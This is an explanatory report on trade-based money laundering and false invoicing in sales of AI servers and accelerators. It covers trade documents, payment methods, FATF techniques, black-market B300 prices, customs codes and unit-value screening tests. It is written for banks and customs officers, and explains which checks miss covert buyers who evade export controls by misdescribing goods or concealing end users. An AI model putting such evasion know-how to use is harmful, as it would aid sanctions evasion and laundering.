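# Trade-Based Money Laundering and False Invoicing in Purchases of AI Computing Hardware

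## How trade is documented and paid for, and how it is used to launder money

Trade-based money laundering is the use of trade transactions to disguise the proceeds of crime and move their value. A launderer who has money in one country and needs it in another can arrange a sale of goods between the two and lie about the price, the quantity or the goods themselves. The payment then crosses the border looking like ordinary business. Criminals have historically had three main ways of moving money, according to Pleyer (2020), in *Remarks at the launch of the FATF-Egmont Group Report*: bank transfers, cash couriers and trade. Marcus Pleyer, then president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, was presenting *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), a joint report by FATF and the Egmont Group on how criminals exploit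 trade.

AI computing hardware, which is fairly new to world trade, consists of accelerators (chips or boards built for the parallel arithmetic of AI training and use, such as data-center GPUs), the servers that hold them, and the networking equipment that links the servers. All of it is expensive, and some governments restrict where sellers may send it. A launderer might falsify the documents for a sale to move money, with no interest in the hardware, while a covert buyer might do so to get the hardware and hide the purchase, its destination or its true customer. Whether a false document helps either of them depends on who writes and reads each document in ordinary trade, and when the money changes hands.

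### An honest sale of servers

Suppose a manufacturer in California sells twenty AI servers to a data-center company in Portugal for an invented price of $300,000 each, or $6 million in all. The seller first sends a pro forma invoice, a quotation that lists the kind of goods, quantity, price and weight, and the two sides negotiate over it. Once they agree, the seller turns it into the commercial invoice, which is the bill for the $6 million the buyer must pay. Customs may also tax that amount. *Common Export Documents*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, describes the commercial invoice as one of the main documents that customs officers use to work out duties.

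The seller also draws up a packing list, which gives each crate's dimensions and its net and gross weights in kilograms. Customs officers can check the cargo against this list, and if it does not match the invoice or the measured weight, they have a reason to open a crate.

Next the seller hands the goods to a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport and paperwork. A customs broker, who may work for the forwarder or independently, checks the classification and valuation of the goods and takes them through customs. The forwarder will probably send AI servers by air. Li (2026), using airline industry figures, reported in China Daily that more than two-thirds of AI-related trade by value went by air in 2025. Kerry Mok, who runs the world's largest air cargo handler, named capital equipment such as server racks and semiconductors as the main driver of air cargo (AsiaOne, *SATS CEO*,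 2026).

The choice between aircraft and ship affects how much control a bank can have over the goods by holding the shipping papers. Sea cargo travels under a bill of lading, which the carrier issues. It serves as a receipt for the cargo, evidence of the contract of carriage and a document of title, so its lawful holder can claim the goods. The buyer usually needs an original to collect them, and can sell the cargo while it is still at sea by passing on a negotiable bill. A bank that holds the papers for a sea shipment can therefore have some control over the goods. Air cargo travels under an air waybill, which describes the shipment and allows people to track it, but is not negotiable. Transferring the waybill does not transfer the goods, so a bank that holds the papers for these twenty servers has very little control over them.

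Before the aircraft leaves, the seller or its agent files an export declaration with the US government. They must file when goods under one classification number are worth more than $2,500 or when the export needs a licence, with exceptions that include most shipments to Canada. An export licence is a government's permission to send a set quantity of specific goods to a particular destination for a particular end use. If the servers are on the US list of controlled goods, the seller must also notify the carrier and all foreign parties, on the invoice or the transport document, that the goods may go only to certain destinations.

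Someone classifies the servers by HS code at both ends of the journey. The code comes from the Harmonized System, a catalogue of more than 5,000 commodity groups, each with a six-digit number. According to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies use the system for tariffs and trade statistics, and it covers over 98% of the goods in international trade. So the twenty servers should appear in the records twice under the same six digits, as an American export and a Portuguese import.

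The UK government's handbook page *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering* points out that most customs agencies focus mainly on imports, because duty depends on them. This is a problem for hardware under export control, because the exporting country's government has the most at stake.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who else normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Buyer, forwarder, customs broker and customs; a bank if the payment method calls for it or the bank asks |
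| Packing list | Seller | Buyer, forwarder and customs; sometimes a bank |
| Air waybill | Forwarder or seller, for the airline | Airline, buyer and customs; sometimes a bank |
| Bill of lading | Shipping line or its agent | Seller, then the buyer, often by way of their banks |
| Export declaration | Seller or its agent | Authorities of the exporting country |
| Import declaration | Buyer or its customs broker | Authorities of the importing country |

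No single party holds all the information that would expose a false trade, which FATF and the Egmont Group call a key challenge. Forwarders and brokers have the most complete view of the goods side, but most countries place no anti-money-laundering duties on them.

### Four ways to pay, and who carries the risk

The Portuguese company still has to pay its $6 million. The seller wants the money before it ships, and the buyer wants the goods before it pays, because whichever goes first may get nothing in return. *The Trade Finance Guide* (International Trade Administration, 2022) describes the exporter's side of this risk: "any sale is a gift until payment is received". The usual payment methods divide the risk between buyer and seller in different ways.

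With cash in advance, the buyer wires the money before the servers ship and bears almost all the risk, because the seller might never send them. Buyers dislike these terms, and a seller who insists on them may lose business. The guide recommends them when the buyer is new or has doubtful credit, or when the product is unique or in heavy demand, as accelerators have often been. FATF and the Egmont Group say that an importer who routinely pays in advance is likely to arouse suspicion. For scarce hardware, though, that is weak evidence, because an honest buyer may get no other terms.

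With a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay replaces the buyer's. The Portuguese company applies to its bank, which assesses the company's credit and promises to pay the seller once the seller presents specified documents, such as the invoice, packing list and air waybill. The seller ships the servers and presents the documents to its own bank, which checks them against the letter's terms and collects the money. The buyer's bank then debits the buyer's account and releases the documents so the buyer can clear the goods through customs.

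A letter of credit leaves both sides with some risk. The seller relies on the buyer's bank and can ask for a second bank to add its own guarantee, but it may not be paid if there is a discrepancy in the documents. The buyer pays only against evidence that the goods have shipped, and all of that evidence is on paper. The International Trade Administration explains that banks in these transactions "deal in documents only, not goods". The letter of credit is a separate contract from the sale, and the banks are not concerned with the quality of the goods, so a seller that shipped scrap metal would still meet their conditions if its papers were flawless.

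A documentary collection is cheaper and gives the seller less protection. The seller ships first and gives the documents to its bank, which forwards them to the buyer's bank with instructions to release them when the buyer pays or signs a promise to pay on a set date. The banks do not verify the documents or guarantee payment. The seller is protected only if the buyer needs the documents to collect the cargo. Under an air waybill, the buyer can take delivery without paying, so the guide calls collections unsuitable for air shipments.

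That last point limits how far older guidance applies to AI hardware. Contributors to FATF and the Egmont Group's report named open account and documentary collection as the most prominent payment methods in their laundering investigations. Documentary collection is a poor fit for AI hardware, which mostly ships by air, so a bank looking for false sales of servers should expect to find most of them under other payment methods.

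The remaining method, open account, is used for roughly 80% of the international trade that banks process. The Californian firm delivers the servers and then waits to be paid, typically for 30, 60 or 90 days. It bears the risk that the buyer never pays, but can cover some of it with export credit insurance, which the International Trade Administration's *Methods of Payment* suggests for such sales. Sellers accept these terms to compete for buyers. The bank normally sees only the transfer, such as $6 million from one company's account to another's, perhaps with an invoice number attached. Customs officers have handled the goods and the invoice by then, but they have no part in the payment. Launderers exploit this separation of trade from payment, which the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body modeled on FATF, described in 2012 as a disconnect.

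### FATF's definition and the four techniques

FATF first studied trade-based money laundering at length in 2006 and defined it as hiding criminal proceeds and "moving value through the use of trade transactions", either to make the illegal origin of the proceeds look legitimate or to finance the criminals' activities. The 2020 report kept that definition.

FATF does research, writes standards and assesses how well countries carry them out. The Egmont Group is a forum for financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive suspicious activity reports from banks. An official from UK customs and another from Germany's financial intelligence unit helped lead the joint project team for the 2020 report. The team sent one questionnaire to government authorities across FATF's worldwide network, another to private firms, and a third, written by the Egmont Group, to that group's members.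 It also reviewed FATF's earlier findings, revised the existing lists of warning signs and did a limited review of published literature.

Evidence gathered this way is useful for learning what investigators recognize, but much less useful for judging how common each technique is. It leaves out schemes that nobody noticed. Countries told the team that they had trouble giving even an indicative figure for their exposure, and FATF and the Egmont Group concede that there have been relatively few successful investigations anywhere. The case studies are also at different legal stages, with some ending in sentences and others resting on an indictment or a suspicion. The exercise had a practical purpose in any case, and the Egmont Group's *Publication of the Joint EG-FATF Trade-Based Money Laundering Report* gives raising awareness as its principal objective.

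The 2020 report restates four techniques from the 2006 study, all still in wide use:

- Over-invoicing and under-invoicing: the seller bills the goods above or below their market price, so that value passes to the seller or to the buyer.
- Over-shipment and under-shipment: the parties misstate the quantity, and at the extreme they document and pay for a phantom shipment, in which no goods move at all.
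- Multiple invoicing: the parties reuse the documents of one shipment to justify several payments, often through several banks.
- Misdescription: the seller declares the goods as something other than what they are, for example a cheap product as an expensive one.

Criminals combine these techniques. A network may send one real consignment to look respectable or to test what customs officers check, then submit several invoices for phantom shipments that resemble it. According to FATF and the Egmont Group, falsifying prices and quantities depends on collusion between importer and exporter. An honest buyer would object to paying for servers that never arrived, so a launderer usually needs both companies to cooperate.

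Some laundering through trade uses none of the four. In January 2020 the US Justice Department indicted six Colombian nationals over an alleged scheme with an Indian merchant, who exported consumer electronics to importers in Colombia. According to the indictment, the merchant was paid with drug money collected in the United States. The Colombian importers paid for their goods by delivering pesos to money brokers, who passed them to the traffickers. The merchant allegedly shipped real electronics worth roughly what he had received. If the allegations are right, no drug cash crossed a border and the invoices could have been accurate.

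### Moving money and moving goods

FATF and the Egmont Group write that the aim of trade-based money laundering is "not the movement of goods, but rather the movement of money", so almost any goods will do. One professional network in their 2020 report bought potatoes and onions in the Netherlands and Germany and exported them to North Africa. The importers had instructions to pay into accounts that drug traffickers controlled. Investigators suspected the network of laundering about €400 million over some four years by this and other methods, and the case ended in 2019 with sentences for money laundering and drug trafficking.

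Unlike a launderer, a covert buyer of accelerators uses the payment to get the goods, and fails unless working hardware reaches the right building. FATF and the Egmont Group exclude smuggling and similar acts from their definition of trade-based money laundering. They class them as trade-related predicate offences, meaning underlying crimes that generate money to launder. These offences are easy to confuse with trade-based money laundering because the paperwork looks alike. They warn in their report that officials who find a false customs document may charge the carrier with customs fraud and never ask whether money laundering lay behind it. With AI hardware, a bank could also make the opposite mistake by checking only whether the money is dirty, finding that it is clean, and approving the purchase.

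FATF and the Egmont Group come closest to describing the covert buyer, who has lawful money and a concealed purpose, when they discuss terrorist financing. They do not require the money to be criminal in that context, because terrorists can raise funds lawfully, and they note that some contributors wanted to include the procurement of equipment, from firearms to used vehicles and drones bound for conflict zones. Such buyers are still marginal in the literature, and the report gives far more space to schemes in which the goods are incidental.

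### Three situations

Sales of computing hardware can go wrong in three ways that call for different checks.

In one, a group uses the proceeds of drugs or fraud to buy servers to run, rent out or resell. The goods are real and the price may be fair, but the parties have to hide where the money came from. FATF and the Egmont Group describe a smaller version in which students bought phones and tablets on credit cards, and companies suspected of laundering drug money paid off the balances. Investigators suspected that the devices then went to grey markets in Asia and the Middle East. FATF and the Egmont Group suggest that with more expensive goods, criminals are more likely to buy into an established company, perhaps one short of cash, and gradually feed their money through its existing supply chain. A server reseller under that kind of ownership could show a bank accurate invoices for years.

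In another case, a company buys hardware with lawful money, but its government, location or line of work would lead the exporting country to refuse a licence. The company therefore has to conceal the end user (the party that will operate the hardware), the destination or the nature of the goods. The payment does not fit FATF's definition because there are no proceeds of crime to disguise, but a particular country's criminal law might still treat it as laundering.

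Hardware may also be used only to move value. An Australian investigation that began in 2017 uncovered a similar use of portable electronics. The Australian Border Force found that more than A$500 million had passed through Australian bank accounts since 2014, in a scheme funded by drug sales in North America. The network sent some of the money to accounts abroad and spent some on small, high-end devices, which it exported to South East Asia and the Middle East at understated values. FATF and the Egmont Group mention no convictions. A launderer could do the same with accelerators, or just as easily with watches if accelerators became hard to buy.

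The usefulness of the techniques on FATF's list depends on whether the aim is to move money or to obtain hardware. If the earlier sale of twenty servers were a phantom shipment, a launderer who controlled both companies could use the invoice to justify moving $6 million to California and avoid the cost of the servers. A covert buyer who did the same would spend $6 million and receive nothing. Multiple invoicing also suits only the launderer, because three payments on one set of documents move three times the money but still deliver only twenty servers.

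Launderers and covert buyers can both misdescribe goods, but in opposite directions. The launderer in FATF's example ships something cheap and describes it as expensive to justify a large payment. A covert buyer wants something expensive and restricted to pass for something ordinary. A customs officer looking for inflated values would check whether the goods are worth the invoiced amount, and restricted accelerators declared as office computers would easily pass that check.

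Price checks can also miss covert purchases. A covert purchase may involve real servers, correctly counted and fairly priced, with the end user's name as the only false statement in the file. Comparing the invoice with market prices or weighing the crates would reveal nothing wrong. The same checks would work fairly well against a launderer who had invented a price or a shipment. Paying through an unrelated company could help both criminal and covert purchasers, since it separates the money from the person behind it.

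Contributors to the 2020 report described groups that smuggle goods and then use the same supply chain to launder their earnings. For example, if a broker illegally diverts the twenty servers for a customer whose money is clean, the broker's fee is the proceeds of a crime. The broker could then move that fee through a false invoice for the next consignment.

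## Accelerators, servers and networking equipment as traded goods

Launderers have traded in goods as different as gold and second-hand clothing. FATF and the Egmont Group name three features that recur among these goods: wide pricing margins, long trade cycles that take a shipment through several jurisdictions, and contents that customs officers find difficult to examine. A launderer can choose a product with all three, but a covert buyer needs accelerators and related equipment, and can use these features to conceal the purchase only to the extent that the hardware has them.

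### What is in the crate

Accelerators cross borders as bare chips, as boards, inside servers and inside whole racks. A board carries the chip with its memory and power components. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Wang (2026) described one such board, Nvidia's CMP 170HX, for the US Court of International Trade. A cryptocurrency miner had imported it in 2021. Its aluminium case holds a graphics chip, eight gigabytes of memory and some firmware. The board has no central processor or display output and works only when connected to a computer.

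An AI server puts several accelerators in one case with central processors and memory. Nvidia's own-brand DGX B300 contains eight Blackwell-generation accelerators, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system, has 18 trays, each with two central processors and four accelerators, for a total of 72 accelerators. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling for the manufacturer Pegatron, describes how workers in Mexico assemble such a system. They fit trays from Taiwan and a coolant-filled manifold into the rack, add a power module and a network switch, connect the cables, test the rack and pack it for shipment to the United States.

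Some network switches cross the border inside a rack, and the invoice may not list a separate price for them. Others ship separately, with their own invoice line and usually a different customs code.

### Few makers, many sellers

Nvidia and AMD design most of the accelerators that come up in export control cases, and companies such as Supermicro and Pegatron build them into servers and racks. These sellers learn a good deal about their customers. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an account of the Shenzhen server trade in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, cites prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, who indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal server exports. The prosecutors say buyers of Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators must pass an Nvidia review to join a whitelist and must sign a statement of end use. They also say the maker sends staff to inspect the site for orders of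 eight or more.

The prosecutors also allege that executives at the Taiwanese arms of both companies helped the buyers through those steps. If the allegation is true, a bank should not treat the maker's approval of a customer as proof that the customer is genuine.

Further down the chain, almost anyone can offer to sell a server. 财经杂志 found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty salon owners trying to broker B300s in Shenzhen. One middleman went to a hotel where the owners of some servers were supposed to be staying and met forty or fifty people, all of them middlemen too. He closed no sales in two months, and one would-be buyer offered fake screenshots of large transactions as proof of funds.

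Makers keep some control over the hardware after the first sale because each server has a serial number and its owner normally depends on the maker for repairs and technical help. 快科技 reports that Nvidia has said it will not service or support B300 systems diverted to a prohibited region. Independent repair shops do some of this work instead. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus visited shops in China that salvage components from dead boards and modify them by hand. A buyer in that market may get a board that differs from the one that left the factory.

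### Prices and scarcity premiums

Two published US prices for a B300 server differ by about $150,000. 快科技 gave about $400,000 in June 2026 as the public price of a DGX B300, and 财经杂志 gave about $550,000 in October as the ex-factory price of a B300 server. The price may have risen in between, or the two figures may describe different configurations, but a banker who looked up the model name would find both.

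Quotes are much higher in China, where US rules bar the server's sale. The latest is from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on the South China Morning Post. The table compares every quote with the October ex-factory price. It converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar, the rate implied by figures in Caijing, except in June, where it uses the original report's dollar figure.

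| Date in 2026 | Quote for one B300 server in China | In dollars | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan, in stock | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| June | Over 8 million yuan | About $1.1 million | 2.0 | 快科技 |
| Early August | $1.35 million, delivery in 8–12 weeks | $1.35 million | 2.5 | 财经杂志 |
| September 8 | 10.3 million yuan with tax, delivery in 4–8 weeks | $1.5 million | 2.8 | 财经杂志 |
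| September | Over 15 million yuan, in stock | $2.2 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | Over 17 million yuan, in stock | $2.5 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Early December | $3 million | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

Most of these are asking prices, which dealers have an interest in inflating. The December quote is especially doubtful because resellers in Shenzhen also said that B300 servers had run out. But three outlets report the same steep rise, so the premium is probably real, though its exact size is unknown.

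In the September quotes, a buyer in Shenzhen could sign a contract for a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan and wait for delivery, or pay about 45% more for one in stock. Part of that difference covers the risk that the supplier never delivers. The middleman in 财经杂志 described a supplier who agrees to sell at 7 million yuan, only for the price for immediate delivery to pass 13 million by the time the server arrives. The supplier can break the contract, pay a 30% penalty and still make over 3 million yuan more than by honouring it.

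Some sellers also bundle goods. One would sell a single in-stock server only if the buyer ordered eight more for later delivery. The price of the first server in such a deal depends on how the two sides choose to divide the total.

Older hardware has become more expensive too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 accelerators had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. A lender or customs officer who assumed that computers lose value every year would have badly undervalued these servers.

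Prices can fall in one country while they rise in another. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Owners then offered thousands of B300s for sale, according to people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI equipment, said the rule directly caused the surge in offers. In the United States the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by almost 10% from mid-November, as 方 reports.

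So the price of this hardware is fairly well known only within a particular market at a particular time. A European company that bought B300s from one of those owners might have paid less than the list price in an honest sale. Anyone checking an invoice against the market price first has to decide which market to use.

### Value by weight

Customs officers can also divide the declared value by the weight. Suppose, for illustration, that an eight-accelerator server weighs 150 kilograms. At $550,000 it is worth about $3,700 per kilogram, and at the $3 million quoted in China it is worth $20,000 per kilogram.

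A loose accelerator board is worth more per kilogram than a complete server, because the server's case, fans and power supplies are heavy and comparatively cheap. An eighth of the server's $550,000 price is about $69,000, which is probably more than one accelerator costs, since the price also covers the other parts. If the board weighs two kilograms, again an assumed weight, its value is at most about $34,000 per kilogram.

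Scaling the server's price up to 72 accelerators gives about $5 million for a rack-scale system. If the rack weighed 1.5 tonnes, that would be about $3,300 per kilogram, close to the server's figure. The real price could be well above or below this estimate, because a rack contains different processors and much more networking and cooling equipment.

By these rough estimates, the hardware is worth far more per kilogram than food. Twenty B300 servers would cost $11 million at the ex-factory price and weigh three tonnes on the same assumption. To accurately invoice $11 million of potatoes at a dollar a kilogram, a launderer would have to ship 11,000 tonnes.

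Weight is much less useful for telling one server from another. If an A100 server weighed 150 kilograms, the same as a new B300 server, its $82,000 value would work out to about $550 per kilogram, less than a sixth of the B300's.

### Customs codes

The Harmonized System puts computers and their processing units in heading 8471, computer parts and accessories in 8473, and integrated circuits in 8542. Network switches normally go in 8517, with telephones and other communications equipment. The United States adds four digits to the system's six-digit codes.

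Even a ten-digit tariff code gives little indication of what a piece of AI hardware is worth. US code 8471.50.0150 covers both the GB300 rack and a small motherboard with a single AMD processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, the subject of U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026). Both fall under the code because they are units that process data, and their speed and price do not affect the classification.

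The tariff code for the trays that go into the rack has the same first six digits as the code for the finished product. One item under 8471.50 could therefore be a tray with four accelerators, a rack with 72, or a motherboard for a compact desktop computer. An average price per item for that code would not reflect the price of any of them.

Accelerator boards often enter the United States as computer parts, under tariff subheading 8473.30. The court classified the CMP 170HX under 8473.30.1180, which also covers unfinished logic boards and boards that draw images on a screen. Another line, 8473.30.5100, covers computer parts that don't fit a more specific line. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) placed an AI accelerator unit there, and the agency's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing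 Unit from Taiwan* (2025) did the same for a plug-in graphics unit.

Specialists can disagree in good faith about which tariff code applies. Customs accepted the importer's classification of the CMP 170HX in 2022, but government lawyers later argued in court for heading 8543, which covers electrical machines that fit nowhere else. Wang agreed with the importer about the code but not about its claim to a duty exemption. An unexpected code is therefore weaker evidence of deception than a false product name. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a case of the latter, in which US prosecutors allege that a smuggling network declared its goods as "adapters".

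The US government faced the same difficulty when it decided to tax certain advanced chips. Since January 15, 2026, it has charged a 25% tariff on some goods under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The tariff applies only to goods that are or contain a logic chip meeting set technical limits, including one on total processing performance (EY, 2026). Importers using these codes must declare whether their goods are covered, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The declaration gives customs officers a detail that the code omits, but they depend on the importer to answer truthfully. It also covers imports, whereas a covert buyer usually wants to get the goods out of the United States.

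Most people call Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips, which adds to the confusion. The government's fact sheet on the tariff named both products, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out that the tariff does not overlap with the earlier tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, which apply to codes in other chapters. A bank that searched its records for "AI chips" under heading 8542 would miss the boards, servers and racks.

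### Comparison with the goods launderers use

Clothing and food suit launderers partly because people keep buying them. FATF and the Egmont Group note that repeated shipments of clothing to the same place are not necessarily suspicious, and that fresh produce spoils, so the market does not fill up. Some networks even ship worthless second-hand textiles with no intention of selling them, then dump them on arrival. Servers, by contrast, last for years and need a building with enough power and cooling. A small company that bought twenty servers every month would have to explain where they went, although a reseller could name its customers.

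Cheap goods also let a criminal group own the whole supply chain, because setting up companies at both ends costs little. A group doing this with servers would need millions of dollars for its first real shipment and would probably attract more attention from officials, but it could move far more money with each invoice.

Vehicles are probably the closest match to this hardware. They are expensive and durable, each has its own identification number, and they have both authorized dealers and a large second-hand market. FATF and the Egmont Group describe a criminal group that declared damaged cars at the right price when they left the country and at a much lower price at transhipment points, even though the market for damaged cars was relatively transparent at the time. The same could happen with servers unless someone compares the declarations made at each stage of the journey.

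Another group used money from drug crime and tax fraud to buy luxury cars in Germany. It created a false sales record and persuaded a legitimate supplier in Italy to deliver large numbers of vehicles every year. The supplier's reputation made the business look respectable. A server maker's reputation might do the same for a customer that had passed the maker's review.

Among the features that help launderers, a variable price is the one AI hardware most clearly has, at least where export controls have split the market. Its trade cycles are also long. A legitimately traded GB300 rack may contain parts from China, Taiwan and Vietnam, be assembled in Mexico and end up in the United States, so a complicated route is not suspicious in itself. Only a few companies make the hardware, and they screen their customers, but the resale market has more sellers, and a bank that finances a later sale may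 be dealing with a broker who has never owned a server.

How easily the hardware can be resold is harder to judge. Thousands of B300s came onto the market within days of the November rule, and five-year-old servers still sold, so a launderer could reasonably expect to resell a server. But the middleman in Shenzhen could not complete a sale even during a severe shortage, because buyers and sellers did not trust each other. Phones are easier to sell, since a shop can take a few at a time from a stranger. A covert buyer who means to keep the hardware needs a resale market only as a place to buy.

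Portable electronics appeal to launderers because they are easy to misdescribe and misvalue, and much the same is true of AI hardware. The CMP 170HX boards ran more slowly than their importer expected until Nvidia sent new firmware, which the importer downloaded and installed after the boards had cleared customs. The update did not change the boards' appearance, so an officer could not have detected it by looking at them.

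Even people who handle the goods may not know what they are worth. One man told 财经杂志 that he had arranged transport for two B300 servers from Japan to China in the spring of 2026, and that a friend had valued them at 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each. He said he later looked up the model, phoned the manufacturer and learned that the pair would sell in Shenzhen for more than 10 million yuan.

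## False prices: over-invoicing and under-invoicing

Over-invoicing and under-invoicing move value across a border inside a real sale of real goods, and a simple formula gives the amount:

value moved = quantity × (invoice price − market price)

If the invoice price is above the market price, the difference goes to the seller, and if it is below, the difference goes to the buyer. Suppose a company orders 50 AI servers with a market price of $300,000 each, which is also an invented figure.

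| | Honest invoice | Over-invoiced | Under-invoiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $300,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 |
| Invoice total | $15 million | $22.5 million | $3 million |
| Market value of the servers | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Value moved | None | $7.5 million to the seller | $12 million to the buyer |

Over-invoicing suits a launderer who has money in the buyer's country and wants it in the seller's. The buyer wires $22.5 million for servers worth $15 million, and the seller keeps the extra $7.5 million and can use the invoice to explain the payment. Under-invoicing moves value from the seller's country to the buyer's. The buyer pays $3 million for the same servers, resells them for $15 million, and keeps the $12 million difference. The Australian network that exported portable electronics at understated values moved value this way.

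A covert buyer has less use for false prices. Over-invoicing only makes the hardware more expensive. Under-invoicing makes a $15 million purchase look like a $3 million one, which might attract less attention, but a commercial seller still wants the full price. The buyer has to pay the remaining $12 million some other way, and that second payment leaves its own trace.

The seller's accounts would also look odd, because a reseller that paid its supplier nearly $15 million and received $3 million from its customer would seem to have lost about $12 million on one order. A bank that handled both payments could notice this without knowing anything about servers.

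### Why both sides have to agree

False pricing requires collusion, because an honest buyer would not overpay by $7.5 million and an honest seller would not give up $12 million. The collusion need not involve everyone at both companies. A purchasing manager might approve an inflated price in return for a share of it, in which case the employer is a victim.

An importer can also falsify a price without the seller's help. An importer who bought the servers honestly for $15 million could show customs a forged invoice for $3 million to reduce the duty. The forgery moves no value between buyer and seller, and the bank transfer still shows $15 million, so customs could expose it by comparing the invoice with the payment. The World Customs Organization's *Illicit Financial Flows via Trade Mis-invoicing* (2018), a study compiled at the G20's request, recommends giving customs services the mandate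 and resources to make that comparison.

A manufacturer is unlikely to help falsify a price. It sells the same model to many customers, so a server invoiced at only $60,000 would stand out in its sales records, which its auditors also see. When demand exceeds supply, it has no commercial reason to give a large discount. It would also risk a very large business to benefit one customer.

Many of the schemes that FATF and the Egmont Group describe involve small and medium-sized businesses. Some involve large multinationals, often through overseas subsidiaries whose trading relationships are looser because they are distributing products in new markets.

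The risk is higher with resellers. A reseller can set a different price for each deal, and may have no other sale of the same configuration to compare it with. It can also attribute a high price to scarcity and a low one to age or damage. Sales between companies with a common owner are riskier still, because neither side loses by agreeing to a false price.

### Duty, value-added tax and profits

False prices also change what the parties owe in tax. If the 25% US tariff on certain advanced chips applied to all 50 servers, the importer would owe $3.75 million on an accurate invoice. The duty would fall to $750,000 at $60,000 per server and rise to about $5.6 million at $450,000. A launderer using the higher price would pay 25 cents in extra duty for every dollar moved, but would avoid this cost in the many countries where computers enter duty-free.

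This agrees with the pattern described in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries* (Nitsch, 2017). Over-invoiced imports are typically in product categories with low or zero tariffs, while under-invoicing to avoid duty is probably the most prominent form of misinvoicing overall.

Import value-added tax (VAT) gives buyers a similar incentive to declare less. At a 20% rate, the tax on the 50 servers would be $3 million on the accurate invoice and $600,000 on the low one. A registered business can usually reclaim import VAT, so its gain may be only temporary. A buyer who cannot reclaim it saves $2.4 million permanently.

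Exporters can have the opposite incentive if their government pays rebates or subsidies according to declared value. Nitsch describes how Turkish exporters in the early 1980s overstated or invented shipments to collect such benefits. According to *$10 billion loss from efforts to evade China tariffs report says*, a research summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, researchers attributed about $12 billion of the gap between US and Chinese trade figures to changes in China's VAT rebates, which encouraged exporters to declare more. They also estimated that the United States may have lost $10 billion of tariff revenue in 2020 because importers declared too little.

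A false price is weak evidence of laundering until someone has ruled out a tax motive. Nitsch notes that nobody knows how much misinvoicing is done to move capital secretly out of a country.

Customs and tax authorities also have different reasons to check invoice prices. An over-invoiced import raises the buyer's recorded costs and lowers its taxable profit, so the government loses income tax but may collect more customs duty. Customs services have traditionally concentrated on under-invoiced imports. In a survey that the WCO study cites, 62% of customs services named a narrow or non-existent mandate as their biggest obstacle in fighting money laundering. Servers declared at an inflated $450,000 could easily pass through customs and be questioned only when a tax inspector reads the buyer's accounts, perhaps years later.

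Sales within a corporate group are harder to judge because an unusual price can be legal. Transfer pricing is the setting of prices between companies under common control. Tax authorities compare these prices with the arm's length price, which is what unrelated companies would have agreed on in the same circumstances. Eden (2018) distinguishes ordinary transfer pricing from transfer price manipulation, and lists customs duties, exchange controls and income tax differences as outside influences on the prices multinationals choose.

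For example, a manufacturer might sell the $300,000 server to its own distribution company for $240,000 because that company pays for marketing, storage and support. The price is 20% below what a customer pays but may still be correct. A price of $60,000 would be much harder to justify.

Common ownership also removes the need for a second payment, which would otherwise leave a trace of the under-invoicing. If one person owns both the exporter and the importer, the importer keeps the $12 million that the exporter loses, so there is nothing to repay. A bank would have to know who owns the two companies, or see both sets of accounts, to understand what had happened.

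### How a unit-value test works

Customs services and researchers look for false prices by comparing unit values. The best-known version, the price filter method, often relies on the interquartile range, which is the span covered by the middle half of the prices in a group. It works as follows:

1. The analyst builds a reference group of comparable sales, usually all the records under the most detailed customs code for a year, and sometimes only those with one partner country.
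2. For each record, the analyst divides the declared value by the number of items or by the weight.
3. The analyst sorts the results and finds the lower quartile, with a quarter of the records below it, and the upper quartile, with a quarter above it.
4. The analyst flags every record outside those two limits.
5. To estimate the misinvoiced amount, the analyst multiplies the quantity by the distance between the declared price and the nearer limit.

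Suppose that prices for comparable servers have a lower quartile of $250,000, a median of $300,000 and an upper quartile of $350,000. The order at $450,000 per server is $100,000 above the upper quartile, so the test estimates the misinvoiced amount at $5 million, though the true figure is $7.5 million. For the order at $60,000 per server, the estimate is $9.5 million, though the true figure is $12 million.

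Pak and Zdanowicz (2002) cited this gap in *U.S. Trade with the World* as one reason to consider their estimates conservative. They took the interquartile range from the US transfer-pricing rules under section 482, by which the tax authority would adjust an abnormal price all the way to the median. In the server example, that adjustment would recover the full $7.5 million or $12 million.

Quartile limits will flag about half of all records in a group with widely spread prices, even if every trader is honest. A stricter rule, from the statistician John Tukey, usually flags only prices more than one and a half times the interquartile range beyond a quartile. The interquartile range here is $100,000, so the limits are $100,000 and $500,000. The $60,000 servers would still be flagged, but the $450,000 servers would not.

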